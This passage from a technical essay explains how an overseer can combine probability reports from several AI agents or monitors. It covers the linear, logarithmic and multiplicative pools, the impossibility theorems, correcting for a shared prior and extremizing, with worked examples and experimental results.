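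The logarithmic pool gives 0.80 either way, because the evidence adds the same amount to every agent's log-odds and so to their average. The multiplicative pool gives 0.80 if the overseer pools first and 0.94 if the agents update first, because each report then includes the test result and the product counts it twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) states more generally that a weighted product is externally Bayesian only if the weights sum to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew do call multiplicative pools externally Bayesian, but they consider only evidence that rules out some outcomes. The likelihoods are then 0 or 1, and multiplying 0 or 1 by itself changes nothing.

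If only the second agent sees the test, the multiplicative pool is the one that updates correctly. The second agent's report rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the multiplicative pool of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.80, the same as updating the original pool on the test. The logarithmic pool gives only 0.67. Dietrich and List use the term individualwise Bayesianity for a pool's ability to update correctly on evidence that one agent has seen. No weighted product of two or more reports can update correctly on both shared and private evidence, because evidence that everyone has seen requires weights that sum to 1, and evidence that only one agent has seen requires that agent's weight to be 1. The choice of pool therefore depends on whether the agents' evidence is shared or private.

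The logarithmic pool also fails eventwise independence. Suppose two agents give these reports:

| | Fault in login code | Fault in payment code | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.224 |

Both agents give "no fault" a probability of 0.2, but the pool gives it 0.224. If the overseer first merges the two faults into one outcome, the agents agree and the pool gives 0.200. The difference is small here but grows as the agents disagree more about where the fault is. If they report (0.79, 0.01, 0.2) and (0.01, 0.79, 0.2), the logarithmic pool gives "no fault" 0.53. Each agent is 80% sure that there is a fault, yet the pooled probability of a fault is below half, only because each is confident about a different place. An overseer who uses this pool should therefore decide which outcomes matter before pooling.

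The linear pool gives 0.2 in all of these cases, but it doesn't preserve independence that the agents agree on. Suppose one agent gives the login code and the payment code each a 0.8 probability of working, the other gives each 0.2, and both agents consider the two events independent. Their probabilities that both parts work are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The pooled probability for each part is 0.5, so independence would require 0.25, which is what the logarithmic pool gives.

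Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give a similar example and explain that the logarithmic pool always preserves agreed independence when there are only two yes/no events, but can fail to when there is a third. Suppose two agents agree that two settings are each on with probability 0.5, independently. If both settings are on, one agent expects a crash with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In every other case, both agents give a crash a probability of 0.5. The logarithmic pool over all eight combinations of settings and crash outcomes gives each setting a probability of 0.44 of being on. It gives a probability of 0.17 that both are on, whereas independence would require 0.20. The agents' disagreement about crashes has changed the pooled probabilities for the settings, on which they agreed.

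With three or more outcomes, the three pools compare as follows:

| Requirement | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity when agents agree about everything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unanimity when they agree about one event | Yes | No | No |
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No |
| Agreed independence | No | Only with up to four outcomes | Only with up to four outcomes |

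### The theorems

Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, with at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity and eventwise independence. Any other formula must violate at least one of these conditions. Linear pools include the one that gives a single agent all the weight.

Three years later, Genest (1984) proved the matching result for evidence in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*. Under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool, with weights summing to 1, is the only externally Bayesian formula. The main condition, as stated by Roche (2019) in *Composite Bayesian inference*, is that an outcome's pooled probability must depend only on the reports about that outcome, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is weaker than eventwise independence because it applies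 to single outcomes and allows the rescaling.

With three or more outcomes, only dictatorship satisfies unanimity, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity. The first two properties require a linear pool. Madansky proved that if a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same answer whether updating comes before or after pooling, whatever the reports and evidence, then one agent has all the weight.

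Pennock and Wellman report a 1987 theorem by Genest and Wagner about preserving the independences on which agents agree. It applies to rules in which an outcome's pooled probability depends, up to rescaling, only on the reports about that outcome. These include the linear and logarithmic pools and most other proposed rules. With five or more outcomes, no such rule except dictatorship preserves every agreed independence. Pennock and Wellman object that preserving all of them is too strong a requirement, because it includes contrived combinations of events that nobody would think to call independent. They show that the logarithmic pool keeps some of the independence that matters in practice. If all agents agree that an event is independent of some of the other events once the rest are known, this also holds in the pooled beliefs.

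The number of outcomes matters for AI agents because they often answer a single yes/no question. With two outcomes, the logarithmic pool satisfies unanimity, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together, without a dictator. So does the median of the log-odds, since evidence that adds the same amount to every report's log-odds also adds it to the median. For the three reviewers who each report 0.8 that a change is safe, the theorems therefore allow both an answer of 0.80 and a rule that responds consistently to new tests. Unanimity does exclude the multiplicative pool's 0.985, but that would be the right answer if the reviewers had run separate tests.

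Agents might also give probabilities for a few connected statements but not for every combination of them. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* extends the linear result to many such sets of statements. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) adapts this result and shows which sets remain exceptions. One exception is a chain in which each statement implies the next, such as "the fault appears within a day", "within a week" and "within a month". A single yes/no question is also an exception, because it is the shortest such chain.

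### Why eventwise independence forces averaging

The proof of the linear theorem is short enough to sketch. Take two agents and three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$.

1. Suppose both agents give $b$ a probability of 0. By unanimity, the pool does too. The events "$a$" and "$a$ or $b$" then have the same reports and the same pooled probability, so they must use the same function. Swapping $a$ and $b$ shows that "$b$" uses that function as well, and the same argument works for every other event. Call the shared function $G$.

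2. Now let the agents report $x_1$ and $x_2$ for $a$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for $b$. The probability of "$a$ or $b$" is the sum of the two, for each agent and for the pool, so
$$G(x_1 + y_1,\; x_2 + y_2) = G(x_1, x_2) + G(y_1, y_2)$$
The outcome $c$ takes up whatever probability is left, so the reports for $a$ and $b$ can vary freely.

3. In particular, $G(x_1, x_2) = G(x_1, 0) + G(0, x_2)$. Each part is additive and never negative, so it must be proportional to the report. This gives $G(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. If both agents report 1, the pool must be 1, so the weights sum to 1.

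With only two outcomes, there is no $c$ to hold the remaining probability, so the equation in step 2 only requires the pooled probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1, which many rules satisfy.

### Why yes/no judgements are worse

Pooling decisions leads to a more serious problem than pooling probabilities. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts judge three statements about the year 2050: that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level, that if they do the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice, and that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

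| Statement | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gases exceed the level | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| If they do, the ocean is ice-free | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The ocean is ice-free | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

In the discursive dilemma, each expert's views are consistent, but the majority accepts two statements and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A team of AI agents that votes separately on "the tests cover this change", "if the tests cover it, it is safe" and "it is safe" can contradict itself in the same way.

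Replacing the majority with another threshold doesn't help in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for logically connected statements like these, no voting rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of judgements from each voter, treat all voters alike, treat all statements alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. Later theorems drop the equal treatment of voters, use conditions close to unanimity and eventwise independence, and show that only dictatorships meet all the conditions.

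The proof above shows why the same conditions permit averaging for probabilities. A yes/no judgement is a probability that can only be 0 or 1, so the proof still produces a weighted sum, but the sum must also be 0 or 1. If agent 1 says yes to a statement and everyone else says no, the sum is $w_1$, so $w_1$ must be 0 or 1. The same is true of every other weight, and since the weights sum to 1, one agent has all the weight. Probabilities avoid this because the group's answer can be between 0 and 1.

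If the overseer treats the experts' judgements as probabilities of 0 and 1 and averages them, the three statements get 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These probabilities are consistent because each expert describes a different possible future, and the average gives each future a probability of one-third.

Averaging preserves sums but not always products, though. In Dietrich and List's example, three other experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output, and each expert's third figure is the product of the first two. The averages of the first two are €103,000 and 30 million, which multiply to €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of total output is about €3,016 billion. A linear pool keeps probabilities coherent because the probabilities of separate outcomes add up. It can lose independence because two events are independent when the probability of both is the product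 of their individual probabilities.

### Turning pooled probabilities back into decisions

An overseer eventually has to decide, and a simple approach is to accept every statement whose pooled probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one-half, the climate experts' averages produce the same contradiction as their majority vote. Higher thresholds can also produce contradictions when there are more statements, as in this version of the lottery paradox. Suppose an overseer knows that exactly one of 100 files contains a fault, and every agent gives each file a 99% chance of being clean. With a threshold of 95%, the overseer accepts that each file is clean and therefore that no file has the fault.

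Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study rules that take agents' probabilities and return a set of yes/no beliefs for the group. They start from these requirements:

- The rule accepts any coherent probabilities.
- The group believes whatever all agents consider certain, and doesn't believe anything to which all of them give probability 0.
- Whether the group believes a statement depends only on the agents' probabilities for that statement.
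- The group believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

When the statements include every event that can be formed from at least three outcomes, only one kind of rule meets all of these conditions. Under that rule, the group believes a statement exactly when every agent in a fixed set gives it a probability of 1. If the rule must also treat all agents alike, the set has to include everyone. A group of a thousand agents would then not believe a statement even if each of them gave it a probability of 0.999. If the group's beliefs must instead be consistent and include either each statement or its negation, Wang and Kim (2023) show that no rule is possible. They also work out how closely the statements must be connected for each of these results to hold.

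The overseer can avoid the problem by not turning every statement into a belief. Suppose a change is safe only if three independent parts all work, and each part has a pooled probability of 0.96. Checking each part against a threshold of 0.95 would approve the change, even though the probability that all three work is only 0.88. It is better to calculate the probability of the statement the decision depends on, here that all three parts work, and compare only that with the threshold. But this requires a pooled distribution over the combinations of working and failing parts, which separate reports about each part don't provide.

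### Does a pool have to behave like one person's belief?

One reply to the theorems is that a pool need not behave like one person's belief. The overseer has to be coherent, but the overseer isn't a formula applied to other people's numbers. In the approach that Pennock and Wellman trace to a 1985 work by the statistician Dennis Lindley, the overseer treats the reports as evidence, like readings from an instrument, and applies Bayes' rule:

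$$P(y \mid \text{reports}) \propto P(\text{reports} \mid y)\, P(y)$$

Several of the linear pool's failures look reasonable from this point of view. Suppose an overseer thinks that one of two agents has the right probabilities but doesn't know which, so each gets a weight of one-half. The agents report 0.8 and 0.2 that a change is safe, as before, and the change then passes a test that safe changes pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. The probability of a pass was 0.68 by the first agent's beliefs and 0.32 by the second's. The pass is therefore evidence that the first agent has the right probabilities, and the weights should become 0.68 and 0.32. With these weights, the agents' updated reports of 0.94 and 0.50 average 0.80, the same as the overseer got by pooling the reports before updating.

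Elkin and Pettigrew use this reweighting formula, which they cite from Raiffa (1968), to argue against requiring external Bayesianity. The 0.72 came from keeping the weights fixed after one agent had predicted better than the other. Gordienko and colleagues prove that a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same answer whether the agents pool or update first, if they all gave the same probability to what they later learn. In that case, no agent deserves more trust for having expected it, so there is no reason to change the weights.

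The lost independence has the same explanation. If the overseer learns that the login code works, that is evidence for the view of the optimistic agent, who also thinks the payment code works. The probability for the payment code should therefore rise from 0.50 to 0.68. The linear pool implies this rise, since its 0.34 for both parts divided by its 0.50 for the login code is 0.68. An overseer who treated the two parts as independent would ignore what the login result shows about the agents.

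Unanimity is open to doubt too. Elkin and Pettigrew repeat an example from the philosopher David Christensen about a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. It seems the doctor should become more confident, but any average of the two figures is below 97%. When agents have different evidence, the right combined confidence can also be lower than either agent's, as when each checks one of two files that look fine separately but use different units of time.

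To use Lindley's approach, however, the overseer needs a probability for every combination of reports the agents might send, given each possible outcome. Nobody has those probabilities for a new team of language models. A simple pool works without them, and the requirements help to show what each simple pool gets wrong.

The requirements also have more force when the pooled number is supposed to be the group's own opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew consider a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of causing one was above some level. The verdict seems arbitrary if it depends on whether an investigator pools the directors' opinions before or after updating them. They also cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its members agree that two events are independent but its pool does not treat them as independent.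 In the example above, such a group might pay 0.34 for a bet that both parts work, because that is the pooled probability, and sell the same bet for 0.25, because all its members consider the parts independent. This argument has less force against an overseer who has a reason to reject the members' independence judgement and would not sell at 0.25.

Another way to avoid the impossibility results is to let the group's opinion be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as in Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*. An overseer who keeps the reports 0.8 and 0.2 as a set can update each one on a passed test and get 0.94 and 0.50. The result is the same whether the overseer combines the reports before or after updating. Each distribution also keeps any independence it had between events. But the overseer still has to decide whether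 to approve a change when one probability in the set is above the threshold and another is below it.

These results all concern consistency, meaning how pooled probabilities relate to the reports, to each other and to new evidence. None of the requirements depends on how often the agents are right. Copying a single agent satisfies every requirement except the ban on dictators, even if that agent reports 0.99 and is right 70% of the time. A linear pool that fails external Bayesianity could still be well calibrated. The theorems therefore don't show by themselves that sharing probabilities causes overconfidence or that agents will make the same errors.

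### When can every agent gain from a pool?

A more recent result replaces consistency with a question about the agents' own interests. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model a neural network as a group of smaller agents, each represented by a probability distribution over outcomes. They treat the distribution as a preference as well as a belief, so an agent favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. An agent gains from joining a pool if its own log-probabilities are higher on average when the outcomes come from the pool than when they come from its own distribution:

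$$\Delta_i = \sum_y P(y) \ln P_i(y) - \sum_y P_i(y) \ln P_i(y) > 0$$

With two possible outcomes and a logarithmic pool, two agents with different reports can't both gain. If they report 0.8 and 0.6 for "yes", both would prefer a higher probability of "yes", but the pool is 0.71, so the second agent gains and the first loses. If the reports are on opposite sides of one-half, both agents lose, because the pool moves each towards the other's preferred answer.

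With three outcomes, both can gain:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Agent 2 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two agents share a favourite outcome but disagree about the others. The logarithmic pool moves probability from the disputed outcomes to the favourite, which raises each agent's average log-probability from −0.54 to −0.51. The linear pool would leave the favourite at 0.80 and, for each agent, raise the probability of an outcome that agent considers very unlikely, so both would be worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that, however many outcomes there are, a linear pool can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. The logarithmic pool can do this, but for some groups of agents no choice of positive weights makes everyone gain.

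The pool can be a gain in this sense without being more accurate. If the first outcome happens 80% of the time in such cases, both agents were right about it and the pool's 0.90 is overconfident, yet both agents count as better off.

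## Which pooling rule gives the right probability in which situation?

The right pooling rule depends on how the agents arrived at their reports, which the theorems don't model. Lindley's approach treats the reports as evidence. Under this approach, each complete account of how the reports arose implies one correct combined probability. A pooling rule is right for a situation if it always produces that probability.

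The idea predates Lindley's version. In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, Winkler (1968) discussed a decision maker who consults several experts and must combine their distributions into one input for a Bayesian analysis. In *Combining Expert Judgments*, Morris (1977) proved that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own and rescale the result, and derived a multiplicative rule for several experts. Clemen (1986) objected in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* that Morris's rule gives the decision maker no way to express how much their own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. This limitation is also the main problem with multiplying the reports of AI agents.

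### When a report counts as evidence

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) ask how someone should respond to learning another person's probability. Even with only two yes/no questions and two other people who report in steps of 0.1, the full Bayesian answer requires probabilities for more than 300,000 possibilities. They therefore propose multiplying the probabilities as a shortcut, and work out what someone would have to believe for it to match the full Bayesian answer exactly.

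Suppose an agent reports in steps of 0.1. If the claim is true, it reports 0.9 with probability 9/55 and 0.1 with probability 1/55. If the claim is false, those two probabilities are swapped. A report of 0.9 is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the overseer should multiply the odds by 9, which is also the odds equivalent to a probability of 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so the same rule works for a cautious agent that nearly always reports close to 0.5.

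Multiplying can produce more confidence than any single agent has. In Christensen's example, two doctors are 97% and 96% sure of a dose, or odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1. If they each worked out the dose independently and started from even odds, the combined odds are the product, about 776 to 1, or 99.9%.

### Dividing out the repeated prior

Agents often don't start from even odds, and the formula then needs a correction. Let $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ be the agents' private evidence, and suppose it is conditionally independent. Bayes' rule gives

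$$P(y \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n) \propto P(y) \prod_i P(e_i \mid y)$$

The overseer doesn't see $e_i$, only the report $p_i(y) = P(y \mid e_i)$. By Bayes' rule this report is proportional to $P(e_i \mid y)\,P(y)$, so the overseer can recover the evidence by dividing the report by the prior. Substituting $p_i(y)/P(y)$ for each $P(e_i \mid y)$ gives

$$P(y \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n) \propto P(y)^{1-n} \prod_i p_i(y)$$

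For a yes/no question with prior odds $O_0$ and reported odds $O_i$, this is

$$O = O_0 \prod_i \frac{O_i}{O_0}$$

Each agent contributes the factor by which its own evidence multiplied the odds. If the prior odds are even, $O_0$ is 1 and the formula becomes the plain multiplicative pool.

Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent for harmful actions. About 1% of its actions are harmful, and both monitors start from that rate. Each has its own evidence about a particular action and reports a 20% chance that the action is harmful. Each monitor's evidence has raised the odds of harm from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of 24.75.

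| Rule | Odds | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logarithmic pool | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Multiplicative pool, uncorrected | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Multiplicative pool, corrected | 1/99 × 24.75 × 24.75 = 6.2 to 1 | 86% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and each monitor raises an alarm on 49.5% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Each then raises 495 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so an alarm from one monitor means a 20% chance of harm. If their errors are independent, both raise an alarm on about 245 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so an alarm from both means a chance of harm of 245 out of 285, or 86%.

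The uncorrected product treats any report below 50% as evidence against harm, including the two alarms. If a third monitor learns nothing and reports the 1% base rate, the corrected answer stays at 86%, but the uncorrected one drops to 0.06%.

The correction works only if the overseer knows which prior the agents used. Two reports of 20% imply a combined probability of 36% if the monitors started from a base rate of 10%, but 98% if they started from 0.1%. A language model's output rarely includes the base rate behind its stated probability.

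The list of possible outcomes can also introduce a prior unnoticed, because the uncorrected product assumes that all listed outcomes were equally likely to begin with. Suppose two agents both give "no fault" a probability of 0.5, and "a fault in the login code" and "a fault in the payment code" 0.25 each. The product over these three outcomes gives "no fault" a probability of 0.67. If the overseer merges the two faults into one outcome before multiplying, the product gives "no fault" 0.5. Dividing by the actual prior removes the assumption.

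### Counting alarms

An overseer that receives only yes/no alarms can use the same method if it knows the monitors' error rates. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows that acting on a fixed number of alarms amounts to using a probability threshold that falls as the number of monitors grows. In one example, the prior is 20%, and each monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where it should and 20% of those where it shouldn't. Two alarms from three monitors then mean a probability of 39%. Two alarms from six mean about 0.1%, because four monitors examined the case and raised no alarm. The threshold doesn't fall if the absence of an alarm carries no information, for example because the other monitors never examined the case.

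If agents are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent, only the difference between the numbers of yes and no votes matters. Easwaran and colleagues point out that with jurors who are right 80% of the time, a vote of 10 to 0 is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. This follows from the assumptions, but an overseer who saw the second vote should doubt them, because independent jurors with that accuracy would split about four to one.

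### When the average is right

A linear pool is exact when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which holds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, the average of the two. If one meaning is more likely, its report gets more weight.

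The weights are therefore the probabilities of the cases and don't depend on how competent the agents are. This also applies to the overseer in the previous section who thinks one of two agents has the right probabilities but doesn't know which.

Sometimes the reports are about different events. Suppose two agents each try to write a working program, with chances of success of 30% and 80%, and the overseer needs at least one to succeed. None of the three standard pools calculates the chance of that. If the agents' failures are independent, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 86%. If the stronger agent solves everything the weaker one does, it is 80%.

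### When agents share evidence

If two agents read the same test result and both reason correctly, they report the same probability, which is the right answer. The logarithmic and linear pools both leave it unchanged.

The logarithmic pool also gives the right probability when agents are overconfident in one particular way. Suppose two agents each have separate evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, but both double their log-odds and report 16 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is what the logarithmic pool gives. With three agents, the pool is right if each triples its log-odds. For other distortions, the overseer can multiply the summed log-odds by a different factor, which is the idea behind extremizing.

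The same distinction between shared and separate evidence applies when agents estimate a rate. In another of Tammet and colleagues' examples, one evaluation finds 12 failures in 20 tasks and another finds 18 in 20, and each produces a probability distribution for the failure rate from a flat prior. The logarithmic pool of the two distributions is the same as the distribution from a single evaluation with 15 failures in 20 tasks. Their product is the same as the distribution from 30 failures in 40, which is right if the evaluations used different tasks. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, describe Dietrich's more general result that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

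For the three reviewers who each report a 0.8 probability that a code change is safe, starting from even odds, the right answer depends on what lies behind their reports:

| How the three reports of 0.8 arose | Right probability that the change is safe |
|---|---|
| Each agent ran a separate test worth 4 to 1 | 0.985 |
| Each agent read the same result, worth 2 to 1, and ran its own test, also worth 2 to 1 | 0.94 |
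| All three agents read one test result, worth 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Each agent ran a separate test but tripled the log-odds it justified | 0.80 |
| Each agent checked one of three systems, and the change will run on one of them, chosen at random | 0.80 |
| Each agent checked one of three systems, the change will run on all of them, and faults are independent | 0.51 |

Only the first row clears the overseer's threshold of 0.95. In the second row, the overseer can use the formula for the repeated prior, replacing the prior odds with the odds after the shared result. The reports multiply to 64 to 1, but this includes the shared result three times, so the overseer divides by 2 twice to get 16 to 1. Easwaran and colleagues suggest the same correction for people who share background knowledge. The correction requires the agents to tell the overseer what evidence they shared and how strong it was.

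No single weight can replace that information. Tammet and colleagues simulated two agents that each see one shared observation, which is 80% accurate, and one of their own, which is 75% accurate. Suppose the observations are tests of whether a change is safe, and the shared test passes but both private tests fail. Each agent's odds are 4 × 1/3, so both report a 57% chance that the change is safe. The correct combined odds are 4 × 1/3 × 1/3, which is a 31% chance. Any weighted average or product of the two reports with positive weights would still favour "safe", even though the combined evidence favours "unsafe".

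When the overseer knows only that some sources have a common origin, a rough discount is possible. Wu multiplies the summed evidence from a group of $m$ sources by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their assertions once the true answer is fixed. For the three reviewers, a $\rho$ of 0.5 gives odds of 8 to 1, or 0.89. The formula is exact when $\rho$ is 0 and when the sources are complete copies, but is a heuristic in between, and Wu hasn't tested it on data.

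Discussion also creates shared evidence. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three people report 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and multiplying gives 0.90. If the second and third have already updated on each other's reports, both report 0.69, and multiplying gives 0.95 because their evidence counts twice. An overseer that multiplies the agents' beliefs at the end of a debate makes the same mistake on a larger scale. If one agent already has all of the other's evidence plus some of its own, the overseer should use that agent's report alone, even though the axioms rule out such a dictatorship.

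### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues used simulations to measure the loss from choosing the wrong pooling rule. Each simulated world used a known mechanism to generate an outcome and two reports in each of 100,000 rounds, so the correct probability was known in every round. The loss is the extra logarithmic penalty, in bits, compared with using the correct probability. A gambler who bets according to the pooled probabilities falls behind one who bets according to the correct probabilities by a factor of two for every bit lost.

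| How the reports arose | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alternative cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, even prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

With independent evidence, averaging loses 0.089 bits per round, which leaves the gambler who averages with about 1/478 of the informed gambler's wealth after 100 rounds. In the world of alternative cases, multiplying is worse than ignoring both reports and always saying 50%. Of the three rules, the logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss across these worlds, so it looks like a reasonable choice for an overseer who doesn't know which world applies. However, this result comes from only two agents, and averaging loses more as the number of independent agents grows.

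In a further run, the evidence was independent but the prior was 0.3. The corrected product lost nothing and the uncorrected one lost 0.056 bits per round. Their formula multiplies the uncorrected odds by 7/3, so the uncorrected probability was too low. (The paper's text describes it as too high, which contradicts the formula.)

Accuracy would not have revealed most of these losses. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports, the linear, logarithmic and uncorrected multiplicative pools always fall on the same side of 1/2. The average is above 1/2 exactly when $p_1 + p_2 > 1$. The product is above 1/2 when

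$$p_1 p_2 > (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives $1 - p_1 - p_2 + p_1 p_2$, so the condition is again $p_1 + p_2 > 1$. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of both sides, and this doesn't change which side is larger. A test that only counts right and wrong answers therefore can't distinguish the three rules, even though their probabilities may be far apart.

With three or more reports, the linear pool can lead to a different decision from the other two rules. For reports of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.46, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.65 and the product 0.86. The prior correction can also change the decision with just two reports, as it does for the monitors, moving the probability from 6% to 86%.

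The choice of rule matters most at thresholds other than 0.5. In a second set of simulations, the overseer could either release an answer or send it to a human reviewer. When a review cost half as much as the loss from releasing a faulty answer, which puts the threshold at 0.5, all three rules did equally well. When it cost a fifth as much and the evidence was independent, averaging led to avoidable costs of 0.182 per case, compared with a minimum of 0.165. A threshold of 0.95 for approving changes is also far from 0.5.

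### Why no vote or debate can beat the combined evidence

*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to set an upper limit on what any such method can achieve. A summary is a garbling of the evidence if someone could produce it from the evidence, perhaps with added randomness, without knowing the truth. Blackwell proved that a summary is a garbling exactly when every decision maker, whatever the stakes, does at least as well on average with the evidence as with the summary.

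Majority votes, averages, products of probabilities and debates all depend only on the agents' evidence and on chance. Someone with all of that evidence could simulate any of these methods, so none of them can be more informative than the combined evidence. This limit doesn't show whether voting is better than debating, or how close either comes to it.

The theorem also assumes a decision maker who uses evidence perfectly. If one language model points out an arithmetic mistake in another's answer, the correction adds no evidence in Blackwell's sense, but the team may still do better. And language models can do badly with more information, as they did in the maze experiments.

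### Multiplying the beliefs of language models

*Multi-agent decision making* then presents a method that approximates the combined evidence by multiplying the models' probabilities. Each model answers a multiple-choice question five times. A separate language model scores how strongly each response supports each option, and a small network, trained on a few hundred other questions, turns the scores into calibrated probabilities. The method averages these probabilities over the five responses, multiplies the averages across models and picks the option with the highest product.

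They tested it with five small open models from different developers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best of twelve debate set-ups chosen separately for each question set:

| Question set | Majority vote | Vote over 25 answers | Best debate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 84.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Formal logic | 61.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
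| Sentence completion | 80.3 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Common sense | 85.3 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.0 |
| More helpful or harmless reply | 56.3 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| Medical entrance exams | 61.7 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 64.7 |

The product did best on all six, though sometimes by very little. On two sets of 300 questions, it beat the best debate by 0.3 points, or one question. It beat the vote over 25 answers by 1.7 to 3 points, which is the fairer comparison with voting because that vote also uses five responses per model. Much of this depended on calibration, since accuracy fell by 1 to 10 points without the trained network.

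These results are evidence for using graded beliefs instead of votes, but not for the product's level of confidence. Taking the fifth root of every product gives the logarithmic pool with equal weights. This never changes which option comes first, so the two rules would have chosen the same answer on every question. If five models each give an answer a probability of 0.8 on a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool gives it 0.8 and the product gives it 0.999. The accuracy figures can't show which is closer to the truth. The researchers also measured calibration, but only for four models individually.

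The researchers warn that the product is exact only if the models' private knowledge is conditionally independent, which they consider unlikely in practice because models overlap in training data, fine-tuning and tools. Without independence, the product is overconfident and can mislead whoever relies on it. When all five agents were copies of one model, the researchers' method used a single set of probabilities instead of multiplying.

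*SCoOP* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2026) uses the linear pool to combine models that answer questions about images, and gives more weight to models whose repeated answers agree. It uses the spread of the pooled distribution to detect wrong answers. With three large models on a set of science questions, a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one 87% of the time, compared with 76% for majority voting and 79% for the average single model. These figures measure only how well the scores rank the answers, so they don't show that the pooled probabilities are calibrated. Under the weighting formula, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would get all the weight.

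## Should an averaged forecast be moved closer to 0 or 1?

When agents know different things, the average of their probabilities tends to be too cautious, even if every agent is perfectly calibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if the forecasts differ and each gets some weight. The average also lacks sharpness. Forecasters often respond by extremizing, or moving the pooled probability away from 1/2. It is less clear how far to move it, or whether to move it at all when the forecasters are AI agents that learned from much the same data.

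### Why the average of calibrated reports is too cautious

Suppose two agents check code changes, half of which are safe. Each agent runs its own test, which is 80% accurate, and reports a probability of 0.8 for the answer its test supports. Both agents are calibrated. In a typical set of 100 changes, both are right on 64, both are wrong on 4, and they disagree on 32. When they agree, their average forecast is 0.8, but they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. When they disagree, their average forecast is 0.5, which is the correct probability.

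If both agents had read the same test result, they would always agree and be right 80% of the time, so the average of 0.8 would be correct. Agents with separate tests would instead disagree on about a third of changes.

A short proof shows why disagreement matters. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two reports, $q = w p_1 + (1-w) p_2$ their weighted average, $y$ the outcome (1 or 0), and $E$ the average over many cases.

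1. A calibrated forecaster's reports satisfy $E[p\,y] = E[p^2]$. Among the cases with a report of 0.7, for example, the event happens 70% of the time, so both sides equal 0.49.
2. If we apply this to both agents and weight the results, we get $E[q\,y] = w E[p_1^2] + (1-w) E[p_2^2]$.
3. Expanding $q^2$ and subtracting gives
$$E[q\,y] - E[q^2] = w(1-w)\,E[(p_1 - p_2)^2]$$

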